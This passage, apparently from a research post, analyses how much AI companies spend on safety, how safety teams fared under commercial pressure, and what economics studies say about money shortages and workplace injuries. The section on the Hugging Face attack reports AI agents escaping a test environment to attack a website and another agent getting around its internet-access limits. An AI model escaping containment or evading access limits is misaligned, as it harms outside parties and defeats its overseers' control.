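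OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of only the computing capacity it had secured by mid-2023, so the promise was smaller than it sounds. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. If we take the 2023 figure as what OpenAI had secured, the team's share was 0.04 gigawatts. That amount would have been about 7% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 2% at the end of 2025. The share may have been larger if "secured" included chips on order.

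More recent statements from OpenAI are hard to convert into a share of spending on safety. In February 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that long-term, foundational research took up most of the company's computing power and investment, but foundational research can just as well mean work on more capable models. In September, Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of computing power had moved from training to safety. Even if the report is accurate, we can't calculate safety's total from this change without knowing how much it had before. The size of the change also depends on whether the percentage refers to all of OpenAI's computing power or only to the part used for training. If training used 40% of the total, 5 to 10% of training would be 2 to 4% of the total.

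Anthropic has come closest to a direct measurement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how they allocate computing power, and gives the company's own figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Within the research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%.

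Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, as Soni explains, the company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large frontier model, so 6% of the computing power could correspond to a larger share of the researchers. However, the figures cover only one week and could be quite different in a week when a large training run starts or ends. Anthropic also chose the method and did the counting itself. It plans to publish the measures regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company, which could eventually produce something like an audited series.

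The 6% also leaves out the computing power that serves customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week in question. If research and development took between 30% and 70% of that, safety work took between 1.8% and 4.2%, or roughly $180 million to $420 million for the quarter. The 30% and 70% are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the week was typical and that an hour of computing costs the same whoever uses it. It suggests that Anthropic was spending at a rate of somewhere around $1 billion a year on computing power for safety work, not counting salaries.

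### Growing in dollars, shrinking as a share

AI companies' total spending is growing so quickly that a safety budget can rise steeply in dollars while its share falls. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Suppose Anthropic had given safety 10% of the $7.33 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025, and then 5% of its spending in late 2026, which runs at close to $40 billion a year. (Both percentages are invented.)

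| | 2025 | Late 2026, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $40 billion |
| Share for safety | 10% | 5% |
| Money for safety | $0.73 billion | $2 billion |

*How a safety budget can grow while its share falls. The totals are Anthropic's; the shares are invented.*

The company could truthfully announce that it had nearly tripled its safety budget, even though safety's share had halved. At fourfold growth, the share could fall by almost three quarters in a year without any cut in safety spending.

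In the illustrative model, risk falls as the dollars spent on safety rise. The company is safer with $2 billion for safety than with $0.73 billion, as long as its systems haven't become more dangerous or harder to make safe. But the extra money going into capability research may well have both effects. If the starting risk or the cost of halving it rises, $2 billion may buy less protection in 2026 than $0.73 billion did in 2025. The share spent on safety is a crude measure of whether safety work is keeping up, though no particular share is known to be enough.

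The share of spending that goes to safety also partly reflects a company's priorities, but a falling share during a boom is weak evidence that managers would cut safety first in a crisis. The share may fall because the company can't hire safety researchers as fast as it can rent chips. A year in which total spending fell would be a better test, if there were figures for both safety and everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't had such a year because their spending on computing has grown so fast.

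### What counts as safety

All of these figures depend on what the company counts as safety research. For example, a hypothetical company might use 1,000 units of computing power: 400 for serving customers, 420 for capability research, 30 for safety research, 40 for research that helps safety and capability equally, 90 for safeguards and 20 for security.

| What the company counts as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
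|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All computing power | 3% |
| Safety research | Research only | 6% |
| Safety research and dual-purpose research | Research only | 14% |
| Safety research and safeguards | All computing power | 12% |
| All of these, plus security | All computing power | 18% |

*Safety shares of one invented company under different definitions.*

If the company reported 3% one year and 18% the next, it would appear to have increased its safety work sixfold without changing anything.

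Counting safeguards as safety spending can make an especially large difference to the share a company reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate of how much compute its new monitoring uses. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 used for other work, it makes up a sixth of the total, so a company that counts it as safety could report a share of about 17% without employing any safety researchers. Monitoring may prevent serious accidents and may well be worth the money, but it mostly applies existing methods, so the figure wouldn't show whether anyone was studying the failures that current monitors miss.

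Journalists can also change what a company's safety figures appear to cover. Anthropic's figures covered alignment, interpretability and evaluations, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described them as the share of computing resources that went to "safety monitoring". A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had used the 6% to monitor its agents.

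Companies also calculate their computing totals differently. When a cloud provider sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing power and counts it as its own cost. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing power that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that this difference may change the two companies' computing totals by 10 to 25%. If a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety, and counting sales through cloud providers raises its total by 25%, safety's share falls to 4%.

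Companies would have a stronger reason to relabel their work if governments limited the computing power they could use for capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for such a limit. They want it to work even if companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. That makes sense for a limit, but measuring safety budgets the same way would underestimate them.

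Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job and publish totals that auditors could check. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, auditors could confirm a large shift, such as the fall in capability research from 66% to 20% of the total in the paper's example, but not whether safety research had doubled from 3% to 6%.

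## What AI companies did to safety work under commercial pressure

Safety budgets are mostly secret, so the best test of ceselder's prediction is companies' visible decisions, such as closing a team, shortening a round of tests or reassigning engineers. A decision like this supports the prediction only if commercial pressure caused it and safety work lost more than other work did. Several AI companies have reduced safety work since 2024 in ways that might meet both conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made expensive decisions in favor of safety work.

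### OpenAI's safety teams

According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised it. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-4o. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and said it would spread the members across its research groups. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

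OpenAI's revenue was rising steeply when it made this decision, so a shortage of money doesn't explain it. The company's finance chief later put annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The scarce resource was computing power, which the product teams also wanted, and OpenAI showed no sign of cutting product work at the same time. Of the cases here, this comes closest to what ceselder predicted, because research that brought in no sales lost out in the competition for a shared resource.

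In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in a new model. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Automation can do in an hour what used to take a person a week, so a shorter test isn't necessarily a weaker one. But automated tests work best on dangers people already know how to test for. People need time to try unusual things to find new dangers, and this is the part of testing closest to safety research.

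In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) includes a statement from a company spokesperson that OpenAI has leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is partly about wording, since nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities.

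Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job, but that no single team now considers all the risks together. That could matter when dangers combine. A model's abilities in biology and hacking might each be too weak to alarm the person responsible for that area, yet the model could still be dangerous if it can steal the missing biological information from a laboratory's computers.

In this case, the pressure came from investors. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The company had lost $20.92 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors, so it depended on investors to cover the loss. Engadget reports that Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had recently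 closed its video app, Sora.

OpenAI therefore didn't single out safety, and it treated Sora much more harshly. But Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety before Jain, and Chloé Bakalar, who led the company's work on ethics, left around this time. Departures like these can weaken a team even if no one decides to cut it.

### xAI, Meta and Google

Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told The Verge in February 2026 that its safety team had in effect ceased to exist. Musk argued that safety is everyone's job at xAI, and that a separate department would have no power and would exist only to calm outsiders. He said Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without such a department.

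His argument has some merit, since OpenAI's Superalignment team was a separate department and couldn't get the chips it needed. But SpaceX engineers find out quickly when a rocket fails, and government agencies license the launches. An engineer at xAI might never see a sign that a model was hiding its aims, and would have little reason to spend a month looking for one while the next release was due.

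xAI was not short of money either, although it was spending far more than it earned. It had raised $20 billion in January and merged with SpaceX in February. Some former employees complained that it was stuck trying to catch up with its rivals, which fits the experiment described earlier in which participants who were behind took more risks. But one of them also said that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. If so, he might have cut the team even without commercial pressure. Two co-founders and several engineers left in the same weeks as the safety staff.

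The work that lost priority at Meta and Google was mostly unrelated to safety. CNBC reported in May 2025 that both companies had shifted attention from long-term research to products. At Meta, the Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) had lost ground to the company's generative AI product team. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already denied that FAIR was dying and described the change as a new beginning with long-term goals.

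Both companies were highly profitable, and they acted to compete with OpenAI and each other. Their decisions suggest a broader version of ceselder's prediction, in which a company under competitive pressure neglects any research that won't soon improve a product. That includes much safety research and a lot of basic science.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody if the company stopped training models while others raced ahead.

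Anthropic was not in financial trouble. It earned $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and slightly more in just the first three months of 2026.

Dropping a promise doesn't cut a research team's budget, so this case is weak evidence about safety spending. It does show how competition affects decisions that would cost much more than research. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader pauses when the danger is high, helps explain the new condition. A firm without a lead doesn't have that option unless its rival also stops. Anthropic's revised policy is close to what a self-interested company would choose in that position, whereas the old promise required more.

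Later statements from Anthropic take the same position. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a commitment to let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but not to slow down alone. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, listed nine actions over the previous year that he said had undermined Anthropic's safety commitments.

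### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

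In another incident in September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI also delayed its IPO.

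OpenAI held back its main product shortly before selling shares, which suggests that it does not always cut safety to please investors. Yet in the same summer, even after the attack, it split up the work of the Preparedness team. It evidently treats safety problems that have already caused trouble differently from the search for new ones.

The illustrative model gives one reason why. A company that underestimates its risk may spend nothing on safety, and an attack like this one can correct that estimate even if the real danger hasn't changed. But a company that relies on near misses to correct its estimates learns about each danger only after it has caused harm.

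After the attack, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This had a real cost because it took staff away from products that bring in money. However, little of the work was safety research, and Anthropic had commercial reasons for much of it, since business customers quickly notice outages and leaks of private data and may well leave because of them.

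### Anthropic's training delay

The largest shift towards safety so far is Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which became public on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws to slow the development of the most capable AI. He says that in the meantime the company has delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

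Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised the standard of security and alignment that it required before training the next generation of models, and it needed time to meet it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, to help meet the standard, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models for customers. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are now following them.

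These moves are the opposite of what ceselder predicted. The company moved people from capability work to safety and security while competition was close. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so the latest group is roughly 2% of its staff. If each of them cost $1 million a year, the company would be redirecting more than $100 million of labour annually.

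We can't tell how much of this went to safety research in the sense used here. Of the four destinations, only alignment clearly qualifies. According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun to replace outside suppliers' software with its own. Some of this security work protects the public, since a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards. It also protects valuable trade secrets, which Anthropic would have a commercial reason to guard even if it didn't care about public safety.

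### How much the delay costs

Amodei describes six weeks as a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 20%, a figure we have made up, releasing it six weeks later would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue. That is more than Anthropic spends in a year on computing power for safety work, according to the estimate given earlier.

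The true cost could be much lower, because chips that Anthropic isn't using for pretraining could serve customers instead and reduce its spending on short-term capacity. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, and this capacity costs considerably more than capacity under its long contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

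StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it after such a public statement. A third thought people were paying too much attention to the delay and too little to the transfer of researchers, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

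*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, argues that no outsider can check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products on time. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading.

Tech Trenches also found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining for more than a month to better protect the model's weights. The newsletter admits that this supports Anthropic's account in one respect, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But Anthropic made the decision before it had any public shareholders, so the delay can't show how the company behaves when public shareholders are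 disappointed.

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to ABC News. Much of the rise may have had other causes, because the shares were also joining MSCI's global indexes that day, according to Tech Trenches, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

Accelerating development also changes how much a six-week pause matters. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, or 60 weeks at the bottom of the range. Anthropic has stopped only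 one part of its work, so it should lose less progress than a company that stopped completely.

### Why Anthropic did it

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it becomes easier for other companies to adopt and harder for them to ignore. He gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He considers this a strong force, but accepts that competition also pushes companies to be less careful.

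If he is right, safety work partly pays for itself by attracting good staff. In the illustrative model, this would lower λ, the real price of a dollar of safety research, and so raise the budget. But it works only for practices that candidates can see from outside. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to candidates.

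Amodei also concedes that although a leading company has the most influence on others, it speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He says the company sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

Less competition may be part of the explanation. The LessWrong reader who stressed the transfer of researchers also noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. The same reader believed that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. A delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its nearest rivals are slowing down too. If so, Anthropic's behaviour in November is consistent with its decision in February to stop promising that it would pause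 even when it had no lead.

Anthropic's new waiting period is a rough guide to how long a delay the company will accept when its rivals don't have to wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore accepting less than a quarter of the delay that he considers safe and that it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

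### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which would make accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation more likely. Neither warning includes how much Anthropic expects to spend on safety.

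David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety might not keep up. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is some evidence that investor pressure affected how Anthropic described itself, but it isn't evidence about its safety budget. But shareholders who read these warnings before buying will find it harder to complain later that safety measures reduced their profits.

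Ordinary shareholders will also find it hard to force Anthropic to cut its safety budget. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's registration statement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove most of the directors. Investors who dislike the safety budget can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares. But they can't vote the budget down on their own, so much depends on what the founders want.

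### Most cuts came while revenue was rising

| Decision | Main pressure | What the company reduced | Other work cut too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment team (2024) | Competition for customers and for chips | A research team | No sign of it |
| OpenAI, testing (2025) | Competition | Time for tests before release | No sign of it |
| Meta and Google (2025) | Competition | Long-term research, mostly not on safety | The cuts were mainly to other work |
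| xAI (2026) | Competition, and perhaps Musk's own views | Safety staff | Many other staff left |
| Anthropic, promise to pause (2026) | Competition | A commitment | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness team (2026) | Investors, before an IPO | A separate team, with no known job losses | Yes, including Sora |

*Reductions in safety work and related research at AI companies. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the Preparedness team.*

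None of these decisions came from a company whose revenue was falling. They suggest that competition and company priorities can lead developers to neglect safety work even when money is plentiful, but they don't show whether developers would cut it first in a shortage. A company that neglects safety research during a boom might cut it first in a crisis, since its managers have already shown how little they value it. It would also have less left to cut, though, and a competitor in the same crisis might stop racing.

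The cases also aren't a representative sample. Journalists report the closure of a safety team because it makes a good story, and former employees have reasons to describe it harshly. A company gets no headlines for quietly adding ten researchers or for letting a team shrink by not replacing people who leave. The cases show that companies cut safety work, but not how often compared with other work.

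Revenue has continued to rise at the companies with recent figures. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but its revenue still rose by almost half. Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown was partly because its models did worse for a while compared with OpenAI's.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | not calculated | $1.7 billion loss |
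| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

*Anthropic's revenue and operating result. We calculated the first quarter from totals for longer periods.*

According to CNN Chile, Anthropic returned to a loss mainly because of the $5 billion of short-term computing capacity and a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation programme. The loss doesn't mean that the company was running out of money. Headlines about a net loss of $104 billion over nine months are even more misleading, because about $94 billion of it reflects an increase in the value of notes and similar instruments that give their holders a claim on the company's shares. Their value rose because investors thought Anthropic was worth more.

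OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and contracts over a year, was close to $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources quoted by Axios. Meta is a partial exception to the pattern. Its revenue fell by about 1% in 2022 during an advertising slump, and it cut 11,000 jobs that autumn after closing a team that reviewed the ethics of its products. But Meta was not yet selling AI models, and the team did not do safety research.

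Shares in AI companies fell in late November 2026. A lower share price reduces what a company can raise by selling new shares and can frighten managers into cutting spending, but it does not change what customers are paying. Anthropic's latest accounts stop at the end of September, so they can't show any effect on its sales. Its decision to move more than 100 employees to safety and security became public within days of the fall, which does not suggest an immediate cut.

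Anthropic could run short of cash even if its revenue doesn't fall, because it has committed to buying so much computing power. Financial Express put these commitments at about $895.4 billion by the time of the amended filing in November; The New Republic had reported $475 billion. Hindustan Times reports that they include at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business by 2029. The payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026.

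About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within a year of September 2026, according to CNN Chile, and the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, so it can clearly pay for now. But $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level, Anthropic would receive about $288 billion by then. Adding the money it held in September gives $420 billion, which would not cover the commitments, let alone salaries. The IPO raised another $81 billion, which would close the gap but leave only about $54 billion for more than four years of other costs. Anthropic's operating expenses apart from computing and infrastructure were $15.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although some of that was not paid in cash.

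Anthropic's plans therefore depend on growth. If its sales stopped growing, it would eventually have to renegotiate its contracts, raise more money or cut spending that it had not already promised to suppliers, such as the salaries of safety researchers and other staff.

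## What shortage of money and compliance costs do to safety spending

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet had to manage on falling sales. Airlines, factories and oil companies have been through many bad years, and economists have studied what happened to safety during those years. Companies rarely track what they spend on safety, so the researchers mostly counted injuries and accidents and took an increase as a sign that safety had suffered.

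### Injuries at companies short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics with the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. Their main test compared each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher, relative to the average. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Debt in later years did not predict earlier injuries, so it is less likely that injuries caused the debt.

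However, a company with a lot of debt can still have plenty of cash, and in the same test, injuries had no clear link with cash or cash flow. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons probably unrelated to safety.

| Event | Companies affected | Implied effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004 | Companies with foreign profits, which they could bring home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer |
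| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt falling due just when lenders stopped renewing loans | 11.9% more |
| Rises in the oil price | Oil producers' workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% fewer |

*Results from Cohn and Wardlaw, scaled to a change of one standard deviation in yearly cash flow.*

The tax holiday provides a cleaner comparison than the credit crisis, because injury rates at the companies with debt falling due were already moving differently from those at other companies before the crisis. The oil result comes from only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. The percentages are rough because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event was worth. But all three results point the same way, and it is hard to think of one other explanation that fits them all.

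The effect is modest. One standard deviation of cash flow is 14.6% of assets, so a company with $10 billion in assets would have to lose nearly $1.5 billion in annual cash flow for its injuries to rise by about a tenth.

A rise in injuries doesn't show how deeply a company cut its safety budget, or what it cut first. In the illustrative model, a 10% increase in risk corresponds to a cut of about $48 million. That is 14% of the safety budget of the company that pays no damages, but only 4% of the budget of the company facing $200 billion in damages. Cohn and Wardlaw note that investment in general tends to fall when cash is short. Their results support the claim that a shortage of money harms safety, but they don't show that companies cut safety first.

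Safety spending may be especially vulnerable when money is short. It pays off slowly, and because serious accidents are rare, managers find it hard to justify to investors. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

When a company breaks a condition of its loan, the lender gains influence over how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety then gets worse for ordinary employees, and attributes this to lenders' demands for lower costs. An AI developer that had to renegotiate its computing contracts might face similar demands from its suppliers.

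### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking a drop in profits caused by an accident for the cause of that accident. She also allowed for flight length, operations in Alaska and abroad, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

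An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The statistical evidence for this estimate is fairly weak, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That result counts against the idea that some airlines are both more profitable and safer only because they are better managed.

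The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines, for which the estimates imply 16 to 21% fewer accidents for the same increase in margin. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have supervised them more closely. A frontier developer with more than $100 billion in the bank resembles a large airline in its access to money, but no regulator supervises it as the FAA supervises airlines.

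Rose also looked at incidents, hazardous events that did not result in an accident. Small and medium-sized airlines reported fewer of them when profits were higher, as expected, but large airlines reported more. She warns that the data can't separate a change in incidents from a change in how honestly airlines report them. Anyone who uses incident reports to judge AI developers will have the same problem, because a developer that looks harder for incidents will have more to report.

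According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Rose's method could not have found this pattern because it assumed that accidents either only rise or only fall as profits rise. If Madsen is right, an airline far below its profit goal may be safer than one barely meeting it.

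### Companies that only just meet their targets

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found something similar in other industries. Among 868 American companies from 2002 to 2011, injuries were more common at those that exactly met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. They put the difference at roughly 12% in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

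Many of these companies probably met the forecast only because managers pushed for it. Injuries were higher where companies had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can reduce without stopping production, and where employees had produced more. Both findings are consistent with managers saving on training and supervision while staff work faster or longer. The data can't show that a particular manager cut safety to reach a forecast, but investors give managers a reason to try. Caskey and Ozel mention that eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

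*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey that asked financial executives at about 400 companies what they might do if profits looked likely to fall below target near the end of a quarter. Almost 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and development, advertising and maintenance. At technology companies, the figure was 90%. More than half would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value, while only 8% would change their accounting assumptions.

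In another question, executives considered a project that would earn 16% on money that cost the company 12%. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the project would leave profits exactly on analysts' forecast, but at 59% if it would push profits ten cents a share below the forecast.

Graham and his colleagues recorded executives' intentions rather than their decisions, and only 10.4% of the people they approached replied. The questionnaire also combined research, advertising and maintenance in a single item, so an executive who would cut only advertising gave the same answer as one who would cut only research. The survey therefore shows that research is among the expenses executives say they would cut, but not whether they would cut it before the others.

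Safety research would be a convenient thing for an AI company to cut to meet a financial target. By the earlier estimate, computing power for safety work cost Anthropic only 1 to 2.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting all of it would not rescue a company in serious trouble, but cutting part of it could be enough to meet a target the company would otherwise narrowly miss. Anthropic has only just begun to face quarterly forecasts.

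Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. But a company may become less safe when it is about to miss analysts' forecasts.

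Caskey and Ozel found that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in three settings: highly unionised industries, states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In each setting, managers face more pressure to prevent injuries. Researchers who could leave an AI company for a rival may have some of a union's power, and a government that buys AI systems could require a good safety record in its contracts.

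### What carries over to AI

All of these studies depended on having many injuries or accidents to count. The workplaces that Cohn and Wardlaw studied had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees. The airlines in Rose's study each averaged 1.3 accidents a year, but only 0.17 fatal ones. She based her main results on all accidents because fatal ones were too rare for precise estimates.

A catastrophe caused by AI would be much rarer than a plane crash. If a shortage of money raised a developer's annual risk of one from 2% to 2.2%, the same 10% increase as in Cohn and Wardlaw's results, researchers would need a vast number of records to detect the difference reliably by counting catastrophes. They would need about 80,000 years of records from developers short of money and another 80,000 from developers with enough. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so evidence on AI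 will have to come from budgets, staff numbers, tests and near misses.

The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI, because the reasons for it apply there at least as strongly. An injury costs the employer money fairly soon, almost $99,000 by Cohn and Wardlaw's very rough estimate, through higher wages, lost production and insurance. Companies still let injuries rise when money is tight, and they have even less financial reason to protect research that might prevent a disaster ten years from now that would mostly harm outsiders.

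The size of the effect in these studies doesn't apply to AI developers. Factory safety depends largely on known methods, such as maintenance and training, that managers can cut a little at a time, while a safety research team can lose its most important project with one decision. On the other hand, some founders of AI companies care about catastrophic risk for its own sake, and their researchers are hard to replace, neither of which is typical of the companies studied.

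### Three ways a legal duty can affect research

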